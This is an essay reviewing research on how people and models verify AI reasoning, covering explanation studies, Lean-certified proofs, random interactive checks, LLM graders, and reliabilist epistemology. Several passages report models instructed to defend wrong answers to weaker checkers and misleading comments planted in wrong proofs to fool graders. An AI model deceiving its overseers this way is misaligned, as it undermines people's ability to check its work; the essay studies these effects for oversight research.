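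Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with general-knowledge questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the responses included sources or the explanations contained inconsistencies. The effect of inconsistencies suggests that people read explanations and take into account the flaws they notice. Training that makes a model's arguments more consistent but not more accurate, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, would remove this sign that an answer may be wrong.

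Experiments usually limit people's access to outside help, so they may underestimate how well people judge answers in everyday life. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which tested traces designed to be easier for users to assess, excluded 36 participants who copied text from the questions or answers again after being warned. The rule was meant to stop participants from using other tools, but outside a laboratory, pasting a doubtful claim into a search engine or another model is often sensible.

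However, people may not act on evidence even when it is easier to reach. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built an interface for researchers who ask an AI about scientific papers. It breaks the AI's answer into claims, links each one to evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and any important findings the answer left out. 26 researchers edited AI-written text once with this interface and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less after using the new interface, but they did not change its text significantly more. Many thought the extra information could be useful but found it cluttered, and they were short of time.

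Lowering people's trust does not necessarily improve their judgment, because they may also reject more right answers. Palod and colleagues report that Bo and colleagues (2025) tested several measures to discourage overreliance on language models. The measures reduced overreliance but did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the models' advice.

Some researchers have tried to improve on this by presenting arguments on both sides. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the two-sided version was the only one in which people both accepted more right answers and accepted noticeably fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, though neither difference was significant on its own. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si and colleagues, 2024), tested the same idea on factual claims. It found that people relied too much on a model's explanations when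 these were wrong, and that arguments for and against a claim reduced the problem. But people who saw both sides did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine, which again favours evidence over argument.

One of Palod and colleagues' sample problems asks for the value of an integral, and the model correctly answers π²/4 − 2. The counterargument lists mistakes that someone might have made. For instance, if a smaller integral in the calculation had come out as −1 instead of 1, the answer would have been π²/4 + 2, which is another of the options. This gives no reason to think the model made that mistake, but it shows readers which sign to check, and those who know a little calculus can check it.

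When an explanation argues both for and against an answer, a reader who cannot check the arguments may see two texts of similar length and quality and conclude that the answer is as likely to be wrong as right. A model told to argue against a correct answer will usually produce some objection. Two-sided explanations are therefore most useful when the opposing arguments make specific claims that the reader can test. Opposing arguments that only express doubt may make people more likely to reject answers, whether or not the answers are correct.

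### Finding the faulty step

People checking a trace also need to find where it goes wrong, and its format affects how well they do this. Lim and colleagues compared solutions that GPT-5 wrote in six formats. The plainest was an ordinary step-by-step trace. In Plan-and-Solve, the model states a plan and then carries it out. In Least-to-Most, it splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. The researchers planted a single mistake in some of the solutions, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, and asked 50 participants to find the faulty step or say there was none.

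Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, with 26% of the votes against 22% for the plain trace. But participants found the planted mistake in only 57% of the Plan-and-Solve solutions, compared with 95.5% of the plain ones. They also reported a mistake in 19% of correct Plan-and-Solve solutions and 8% of correct plain ones. A plan makes a text look organised, but it also gives the reader more to read and separates the description of the steps from the steps themselves.

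Results for Least-to-Most were more mixed. More people chose it than any other format as the best for evaluating an answer critically. Participants found 90.5% of the mistakes planted in it, which roughly supports that preference, but they also raised the most false alarms, in 21% of correct solutions. Lim and colleagues emphasize those false alarms. However, each participant judged each format only once in this task, so the difference from the plain trace probably reflects only a few responses, and the study reports no significance tests. For factual questions, the researchers planted mistakes in only two of the formats, so readers of different formats did not face quite the same problems. The large gap between the plain trace and Plan-and-Solve is more convincing than the exact ranking.

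These solutions had about four steps on average, and each faulty one contained exactly one mistake. A reasoning model's trace can have dozens or hundreds of steps, and the reader doesn't know how many are wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who worked through a faulty trace and described what made it difficult. They complained that the trace was long and repetitive and had no summary. Several could not connect conclusions to their premises because the model had gone back to correct itself or switched approaches partway through. They also lacked a good way to check individual claims, so they relied on web searches and their own knowledge.

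The users checked different parts of the reasoning. One judged whether the initial plan was reasonable, another looked for the key assumptions and results, and a third searched for passages where the model repeated itself, as a sign of difficulty. A sample of nine people is too small to show how common each strategy is, but each has an obvious weakness. For example, a model can make an arithmetic error while following a reasonable plan, or reach a wrong answer without repeating itself.

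Chen and colleagues describe a DeepSeek-R1 trace in which the important warning appears only near the start. The model had to find which New York Yankees player had the most walks in the 1977 baseball season and how many at-bats he had. It first recalled some statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure", then later repeated the same figures as facts without having found new evidence for them. It also collected figures for another candidate, Roy White, but dropped him without making the comparison. Someone who read only the end of the trace would have seen the figures and the answer stated without doubt.

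To help with such traces, the researchers built a tool that marks suspicious steps and draws lines from each step to those that depend on it. Sixteen people tried it on two faulty traces, one of them with 97 steps, and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The popularity of Plan-and-Solve is a reason not to treat such opinions as a measure of performance. In a separate technical test on 13 traces, the tool caught 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it marked were faulty, so users still have to work out which warnings are real.

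## When does checking the steps justify accepting the conclusion?

Suppose a model produces this argument: a wall is 4 metres long and 2.5 metres high, so its area is 10 square metres, and a litre of paint covers 12 square metres, so one litre is enough. Someone who wants to rely on the conclusion has to confirm the premises by measuring the wall and reading the tin, then check the multiplication and the comparison. They also have to notice if anything is missing. If the wall needs two coats, there are 20 square metres to paint and one litre is not enough, even though every step before the conclusion is true. They have to check all this carefully enough that they would probably have caught a mistake.

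If the premises are true, no step is missing and every step holds, the conclusion cannot be false. In practice, people meet these conditions only in part. Take a long argument with one wrong step. Suppose a reader checks a share s of the steps, chosen at random, and overlooks the wrong step with probability m when looking straight at it. The chance that the argument passes is

false acceptance rate = 1 − s(1 − m)

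A reader who overlooks one error in ten will accept an argument with a single faulty step 10% of the time after checking every step, and 55% of the time after checking a random half of them.

### What Lean certifies

Proofs in Lean come closest to meeting all the conditions. A Lean file states a theorem in precise notation and then gives the proof. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) uses the example that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers n and m. Lean checks that the proof establishes the theorem and reports an error if a step does not follow. Authors can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean flags it, so they can't hide a missing step behind a phrase like "it is easy to see". Lean also checks every step of a long proof equally strictly, which human readers often fail to do.

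AI companies now use Lean for their most important mathematical results. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI fully formulated in Lean its results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, and OpenAI released one less than four hours later.

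The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, which Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains. Both involve picking one number from each row, without using a column twice, and multiplying the numbers picked. The permanent adds up the products for every possible way of picking, while the determinant adds some of these products and subtracts the others. For a table with the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 and the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The determinant of a large table can be computed quickly, but the work in the best known method for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that can be computed with a small number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. The new proofs establish that the two classes differ, so no quick method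 of this kind exists for everything in VNP. They do not settle whether P equals NP.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. An internal version of Claude found the proof and wrote both the paper and the Lean code, and Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. No mathematician had read the proof through when the company released it. That would be a serious gap for a proof in ordinary prose, but Lean had already checked every step of this one, so mathematicians only had to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one the paper describes.

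That job is easy to underestimate. Lean takes definitions as the author gives them. If a slip in the definition of VP allowed a computation to add but not to multiply, it would be easy to prove that VP and VNP differ. Lean would accept the proof, but the result would be worthless. Even ordinary symbols can mislead. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 is 0. The statement that 5 is the only solution of x − 5 = 0 is therefore false there, because 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are also solutions.

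The VP ≠ VNP proofs contain a real trap of this kind. Anthropic's paper claims the result "over every field", meaning every number system with the usual four operations. In some of these systems, 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same, and the permanent equals the determinant, which is quick to compute. The Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that the proof needs a different formula for those systems. A mathematician comparing the Lean theorem with the paper has to check that the theorem covers those systems and uses a suitable formula for them. The article says Lean cannot make this comparison because it has no access to what the paper's words mean.

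The statement and its definitions normally take up a small part of a formal proof, so an expert can read them far faster than the whole proof. An expert can also compare the definitions with those in a second formalisation. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), OpenAI's formalisation runs to about 440,000 lines, and the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. An error in one set of definitions is unlikely to appear in the other unless both models misunderstood the conjecture in the same way.

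Lean can verify only what someone has written in its formal language. It can confirm that 4 × 2.5 is less than 12, but not that a wall is 4 metres long.

### A proof that mathematicians checked by reading

OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem was published in ordinary mathematical prose. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and gave a construction based on a square grid, where some distances occur very often. Since 5² = 3² + 4², for example, a point far from the edge has 12 other grid points at distance 5, and shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these into unit distances. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model disproved this by replacing the grid with points from more complicated number systems, which have many more coincidences like 5² = 3² + 4².

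OpenAI (2026) said that a group of external mathematicians had checked the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine of them describe their part. Daniel Litt says that two OpenAI researchers asked him to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, in particular a construction of infinite towers of number systems. Thomas Bloom calls the model's original proof "completely valid". Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, writes that he does not know enough algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. Even among leading mathematicians, only some could check the steps, and the others relied on those who could.

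The nine mathematicians also wrote a new version of the proof, which takes about four pages. The model had used a suitably large number of primes at one stage, but Will Sawin saw after reading its proof that one prime was enough. The model had also built its towers in a slightly more awkward way. One line in its trace mentions possible "nuisances" with the simpler kind, but the mathematicians say the reason for the choice is unclear. They didn't need to know the reason, because their version works with the simpler towers.

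Rewriting a proof is a much stronger check than reading it, because changing the construction requires working out what each step depends on, whereas a reader may accept a step because it sounds right. The shorter, rewritten proof also no longer depends on the model's text, so it would stand even if someone found an error in the original. OpenAI's model could not give a definite size for its improvement on Erdős's grid. Sawin has since worked one out, which also required him to follow the argument closely.

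This was possible because much of the difficult machinery already existed in published work, so the experts could concentrate on the new parts. It also helped that anyone can understand the statement, which leaves little room for the kind of mismatch that can occur in Lean. For the unit distance problem, people had to check the steps, whereas for VP ≠ VNP the steps are certain and people have to check the statement.

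Few answers come with a formal proof or a review by a panel of number theorists. Most readers have only limited time and a model that will answer questions.

### Random checks by a fallible person

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study what such a reader can achieve. They adapt an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who can make mistakes. The person keeps the claim fixed and repeatedly asks for a detail and checks it. They reject the claim if one check fails and accept it once enough checks pass. If they run out of time first, the claim counts as rejected, which does not mean that it is false.

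Three numbers describe a check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives a usable reply when the claim is true.

A false claim passes one check with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − q), because in the worst case every botched check lets it through. A true claim passes with a probability of at least a × c. For n checks with the same values, both bounds are raised to the power n:

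false acceptance ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

true acceptance ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

The limit on false acceptance holds even if the model is trying to deceive. It does not depend on how the model found its answer, so the person does not need a faithful trace or access to the model's internal state.

The hard part is finding checks with a known q. One good example is a test that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 for the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the tables are

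A = (1, 2 / 3, 4) and B = (5, 6 / 7, 8)

where the slash separates the rows. The model says that their product is C = (19, 22 / 43, 51). The last entry is wrong and should be 50. To test C without multiplying A by B, the person tosses a coin for each column to get a list t of zeros and ones, then works out B × t, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with C × t.

| Random list t | B × t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
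|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Pass |
| 1, 0 | 5, 7 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | Pass |
| 0, 1 | 6, 8 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | Fail |
| 1, 1 | 11, 15 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | Fail |

The wrong product passes for two of the four lists. With tables of any size, a wrong product never passes for more than half of the lists. Suppose a column of C contains an error and every coin toss except that column's is fixed. Changing the remaining toss from 0 to 1 adds the column's error to the difference between the two results. The difference cannot be zero both times, so the check fails for at least one of the two lists. This gives q = ½.

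A wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance, about 3%, of passing five correctly executed checks with fresh coin tosses. The model has to give its final C before the person tosses the coins. If the model had access to the list 1, 0 beforehand, it could get the first column right, put any numbers in the second, and still pass.

The test also takes less work than redoing the multiplication. Multiplying two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes about 2 billion additions and multiplications by the standard method, while five checks take about 30 million.

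Now suppose the person carries out each check correctly only 98% of the time and the model's replies are always usable. More checks then make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

| Number of checks | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 3 | 13% | 94% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
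| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% |

If the person wants to accept at most 5% of false products and at least 90% of true ones, these bounds require exactly five checks. After five passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of the product is at least 26, so a product that had an even chance of being right before the review now has at least a 96% chance.

In practice, someone who finds a mismatch would redo the calculation before rejecting the product, and so would avoid rejecting many true ones. Zhang and colleagues' procedure does not include this recheck. But a person with a fixed amount of attention has less of it for each check in a long review, so c may fall as n rises.

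Zhang and colleagues also compare many small checks with one big one. In their example, a person with a calculating tool checks a claimed product of two 20-by-20 tables, either by multiplying the tables directly or by running five Freivalds tests. Direct multiplication would expose every error if done correctly, but they assume the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of false products could pass. The five tests lower that limit to 3.3%, while at least 91.1% of true products pass. This advantage depends on how hard they assume direct multiplication is. When they halve its assumed difficulty, it performs well enough on both true and false products, and it accepts more true products than the five tests do.

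Most arguments have no test like Freivalds'. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model's conclusion that a ten-session conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, a schedule with a single conflict fails only 1 time in 100. If the organiser also carries out only 90% of checks correctly, it takes 332 passed random checks to bring the bound on false acceptance down to 5%. With perfect checking, going through all 100 requirements once would show whether the schedule has a conflict.

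One wrong step in the middle of a trace may leave every other step looking good, so checking the other steps may not reveal it. A timetable is similar, because a clash shows up only when someone looks at that clash. A wrong entry in a matrix spreads further and shows up in half of all random tests.

Follow-up questions alone do not solve this. An organiser who asks the model to explain a suspicious entry may well find a conflict, but when the model's own replies prompted the question, the chance that it would expose an error is unknown. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept such questions only when the organiser mixes them with random checks at a rate fixed in advance, and even then they count only the random checks as evidence.

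Splitting an argument among several people can also go wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### What the simulations did not show

Zhang and colleagues' experiments used only language models. One model answered multiple-choice questions, and a second, usually smaller, model challenged the answers and decided whether to accept them. The next table shows how often the second model accepted an answer that the first had never changed. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published counts.

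| Answering model | Checking model | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA-Diamond | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA-Diamond | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

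The ratio of 12 rests on only two accepted wrong answers, so the true ratio could easily be much lower. The two rows for Claude are more informative. Haiku's acceptance was useful evidence on graduate-level science, but on the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to test difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

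Sonnet was also told to defend wrong answers on purpose. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, and 9% when Sonnet was told that the checker was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. The difference may be due to chance. Both figures come from the science questions, where Haiku was already a fairly good judge.

These results do not test the mathematical guarantees, because Haiku chose its own challenges, none of which had a known q, and did not follow the rule for how much evidence is enough. The experiments also cannot show how reliably people carry out checks or how quickly they tire. The 98% in the example above and the corresponding values in the paper are assumptions. Until someone measures them, a designer of reviews can use the mathematical model to see which numbers to look for, but not to certify any actual review by a person.

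### Models as graders

Many developers and researchers use language models to check written arguments because experts are slow and expensive, but models can be too lenient. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 university-level problems. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven models then graded the same proofs. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high on average, and Llama 4 Maverick's were up to 0.36 too high.

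Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, and the experts passed 67.7%. Even if Llama passed every proof that the experts did, the other 22.5 points would have to come from the 32.3% that the experts failed. Its false acceptance rate was therefore at least about 70%, and its approval had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.4. Llama was the most lenient of the judges that Gonzalez and colleagues highlight, so this figure is weak evidence about the best ones.

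*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) examines what affects a grader's accuracy. Experts scored 435 proofs, written by three models for competition problems, from 0 to 7. When OpenAI's o3 graded the proofs without reference material, it gave the weak ones, those the experts had scored 0 to 2, about 1.7 points too many. Providing a reference solution and a marking scheme helped a great deal. The resulting system, ProofGrader, uses both and takes the median of five attempts. Its scores were off by an average of 0.93 points.

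Ma and colleagues then examined 50 proofs that ProofGrader had often graded differently from the experts. It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also sometimes treated a fatal error as a small gap. It was too harsh about as often, for instance when it deducted too much for an early slip in an otherwise correct proof. Some models also favoured their own proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own 1.4 points too many on average, even when it had the model solution and the marking scheme.

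A grader with these faults can still be useful for choosing among proofs. When o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, the proofs ProofGrader picked had an average expert score of 4.14 out of 7, while the best proof for each problem averaged 4.62. But the best of 16 attempts may still be wrong, and an average of 4.14 is far below the score for a complete proof.

Ulusan and colleagues tested models as graders of proofs in Lean, where there is no doubt about which proofs are correct. They paired each correct proof with a wrong one. In 50 of the 250 pairs, they added comments to the wrong proof that presented its faulty reasoning as correct. The graders had to pick the correct proof in both orders, because many models prefer whichever proof comes first. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 52% of the pairs with added comments, GPT-5.2 in 40% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 32%. Guessing at random each time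 would give 25%.

The experiment does not show that the comments deceived the graders, because Ulusan and colleagues did not test the same wrong proofs without comments. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as badly on pairs without comments, scoring 46% when the error was a single small change. The graders seem to have been poor at reading formal proofs in general. Lean rejects all of these wrong proofs, and the comments make no difference because it ignores them.

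All of these graders are older than the best current models, which are much better at mathematics and may also be better graders. But a model that writes proofs well doesn't necessarily grade them well. In Ulusan and colleagues' tests, models that specialised in writing Lean proofs were among the worst at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones, perhaps because they had been trained mostly on correct proofs.

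Models used as checkers are most useful when they find an error. If a model flags a division by zero in line 12 of a proof, a person can check that line. If the model accepts the proof, the person has no particular line to check and needs to know how often the model accepts wrong proofs.

The reference material a grader relies on can also be faulty. Experts judged only about 85% of the marking schemes in Ma and colleagues' final collection to be reasonable and of high quality. The less reliable a marking scheme is, the weaker a mismatch with it is as evidence that the model made a mistake.

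### Training models to be checkable

Some researchers try to make the checker's task easier by adding an opponent. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions, which puts the judge in roughly the position of someone questioning a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues summarise experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse with this consultant than with a debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

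Debate can also be part of training, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a critic. The result was encouraging, but it is an average over competition problems with an AI judge, so it doesn't establish an upper limit on how often a judge accepts a particular kind of false claim.

Prover–verifier training rewards a model for solutions that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that it also made solutions easier for human raters to check when they were short of time. This counters the tendency of models trained on human approval to give more convincing wrong answers. Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method, goes further by training a model to satisfy a fixed checking procedure that researchers have specified by hand. The procedure protects against false answers from any model, and the training only affects how often the model's correct answers pass.

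The most recent theoretical work that Zhang and colleagues discuss, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi (2026), does not use a second debater. It treats a task as a long computation that occasionally needs a human judgment, and gives a procedure that lets an efficient program catch a dishonest model using only a few such judgments. The guarantee defines correctness by human judgment, so it does not protect against mistakes in those judgments.

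## Can a conclusion be trusted without following its reasoning?

A biologist who uses AlphaFold, the system Melanie Mitchell compared reasoning models to, has no steps to check. AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids. The philosopher Juan Durán writes in *Beyond Transparency* (2026) that it can do this with atomic accuracy even when nobody knows the structure of a similar protein. An article by FirstPrinciples points out that AlphaFold does not explain why proteins fold as they do.

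Biologists rely on AlphaFold because its predictions have matched structures that laboratories measured. In the CASP contests, entrants predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) concludes from this case that people who rely on an opaque system need good evidence that it is reliable for their task and must be able to trust the researchers who tested it, but do not have to trust the system itself.

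### Reasons or reliability

Philosophers disagree about whether evidence of that kind is enough, or even necessary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* defines internalism as the view that only factors internal to a person can justify a belief. In its most common form, internalism requires people to have access to their reasons. Externalists think that facts outside the person count too. The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979 in "What Is Justified Belief?". On his account, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

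Someone who recognises a neighbour across a field may be unable to say which features they recognised. A reliabilist would still call the belief justified, as long as the person's eyesight and memory usually get such things right. By the same standard, someone could be justified in believing a model's answer without reading the trace, if the model is in fact reliable on such questions.

Laurence BonJour attacked this view in 1980 with the story of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and his clairvoyance produced it, so it is justified according to simple reliabilism. BonJour thought this was wrong, because Norman has no more reason to accept the belief than he would have to accept a random hunch. People who believe a chatbot only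 because its answers sound confident are in Norman's position, even if the chatbot is reliable.

The objection is convincing, but it doesn't show that Norman has to understand how he gets his beliefs. Suppose he writes down his next 200 hunches, checks them against the newspapers and finds that they are all true. He still has no idea how clairvoyance works, but he now has the evidence of his reliability that he lacked before, and so has a good reason to believe the next hunch.

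### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Nico Formanek applied Goldman's idea to computers in 2018 and called the result computational reliabilism. They also ask people to give reasons for thinking that a process is reliable, which answers BonJour. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) therefore call the theory a hybrid of the two views.

In Durán's current version, people are justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it, and a reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time. This includes cases the system has not met yet, so a good record is evidence of reliability but does not amount to it. He groups the other evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, under three headings:

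- Technical performance covers such things as tests on new data, error rates and the past success of the methods used. The software of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses, would have done badly here, because its makers had not tested it thoroughly.
- Scientific practice covers the concepts and theories that the developers built into the system, and the expertise of the people who set it up and run it.
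- Social assessment covers what happens when other researchers try to replicate the results, compare them with established knowledge and argue about them.

Durán compares this with how people come to rely on a microscope. They have the laws of optics, an observer who knows how to use the instrument, and a community of scientists who can dispute the observer's reports. No single indicator guarantees reliability. Durán does not settle how to weigh indicators that conflict, which is a gap because such conflicts make a case hard to judge.

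None of this requires transparency, which Durán defines as showing how a system's inner workings led to its output. In 2020, researchers used the BenevolentAI system to search biomedical data for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A defender of transparency would justify the choice by showing the links the system found, such as the drug's effect on a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. Durán thinks it is circular to justify an output by the functions that computed it. Knowing how the system arrived at baricitinib doesn't establish whether the drug helps against COVID-19.

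This is a good argument about a system's inner workings, but it applies less well to reasons people can check themselves, such as the multiplication that showed 2,047 is not prime. A laboratory can likewise test whether baricitinib blocks the protein. Such explanations can supply evidence that does not depend on the system, though they are not necessary for justification.

Durán's main example of the danger of relying on accuracy alone is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photos. They trained it to distinguish people who were wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954, so given one photo from each group, it would rate the wanted or convicted person as more likely to be a criminal about 95% of the time. Durán takes the figure to mean that 95% of its classifications were correct, but AUC doesn't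 measure that. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

Durán still considers the system unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only faces. But by his own definition, the network would be reliable if it classified most new faces correctly, however little information about crime it contained. His stronger objection, mentioned in a footnote, is that the network's accuracy might not hold up on a larger and more varied set of photos.

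### Which cases does the figure describe?

A reliability figure always describes a class of cases, and any one case belongs to many classes. Someone who identifies a bird at dusk is using eyesight, eyesight in poor light, and eyesight in poor light on small brown birds, and these are not equally reliable. Reliabilists have to say which class determines whether the belief is justified. This is called the generality problem, and PhilPapers lists a 1998 paper by Earl Conee and Richard Feldman as the classic statement of it. Narrowing the class to this one belief does not help, because its reliability would then be either 0% or 100%, so every true belief would be justified and every false one unjustified.

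For practical purposes the problem is easier. Suppose a system works out people's pensions and gets 95% of all cases right. It does much worse with people who have worked in two countries. They make up 4% of applicants, and it gets only 70% of their pensions right. With 10,000 applicants, the numbers are:

| Applicants | Number | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked in one country | 9,600 | 9,220 | 380 | 96% |
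| Worked in two countries | 400 | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

A woman who has worked in Germany and Austria should use the 70%. The 95% is a correct average, but nearly all the people in it lack the feature that makes her case difficult. Someone who knows nothing about an applicant's history should use the 95%. In general, people should use the narrowest class they know the case belongs to, provided it contains enough cases to give a usable figure. The 70% comes from 280 correct results out of 400, so the true rate probably lies between 65% and 75%. If the system has handled only ten people who worked in Germany and Austria and got seven right, the true rate for that group could be from about 35% to 93%, so the figure for the larger class is more useful to her.

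The woman may not know that her case is unusual, especially if she worked in Austria for only three years in her twenties. She couldn't learn this from a bare answer of €1,140 a month. If the explanation mentions a treaty on combining pension rights from two countries, she learns that her case is in the difficult class, and her confidence in the answer should fall from 95% to 70%, however well the explanation reads. If the explanation lists only her German contributions, she has probably found a mistake.

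An adviser who does not know the applicants can still use the explanations, though with less certainty. Suppose the explanations mention foreign work for 80% of the people who have worked in two countries and, wrongly, for 5% of the others. Of 10,000 explanations, 800 then mention it, 320 of them correctly. If mentioning foreign work is otherwise unrelated to whether the answer is right, about 86% of those 800 answers are right, compared with 96% of the rest.

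People can learn when to doubt a model's conclusion without an explanation of its reasoning. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure, so biologists can see which parts are more likely to be wrong.

In the pension example, somebody had already noticed the difficult class and counted its errors, but often nobody has. For this reason, Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a track record alone cannot justify believing that a deep-learning model is reliable. In many fields, strange cases are common overall, but each one is rare, so even a large test will miss many of them. Training can also produce several models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use. Because the models are opaque, scientists usually can't tell which will go wrong, or where.

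Testing can miss rare mistakes. A system that makes one mistake in every 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 cases without any (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A test of about 3,000 cases lowers that chance to 5%, but the result still applies only to cases like those in the test. Duede still accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on models whose reasoning they cannot follow. He thinks this justification is of a new kind, different from the one they have for relying on instruments or human experts.

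The philosopher Paul Humphreys worried about serious errors that are too rare to change a system's statistics. If a face-recognition system with an excellent record placed an innocent person at the scene of a crime, he thought that one error could be enough to stop calling the system reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that people should first find out whether the error was a random fault, for instance by running the system again. If the error recurs, they should look for the indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. They may find that the system is reliable for uncovered faces but not for people in surgical masks, and can then limit the claim of reliability to uncovered faces.

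That is sensible, but a limit that people discover after a mistake helps only later suspects. And if a system's defenders could redraw its range after every error to exclude it, they would never have to call the system unreliable, so they need to state the range in advance.

### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability should describe the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how the person interprets a system's output. In their example, a rescue robot's screen shows a camera image with the label "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows how the system can fail is likely to be more cautious. The robot's radiation map was designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory even if the map is working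 perfectly.

Palod and colleagues' experiment supports this amendment, because readers who reject many right answers can be less reliable than the model. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating complementarity, the kind of joint performance that Fok and Weld describe, as one indicator of the human-AI team's reliability.

Schmidt and Blatt also want the required level of reliability to rise with the stakes. They use a well-known example in which someone remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and decides to deposit a cheque then. Most people would say that this person knows the bank will be open if a delay would cost only a small fee, but would expect the person to check if a delay would be disastrous.

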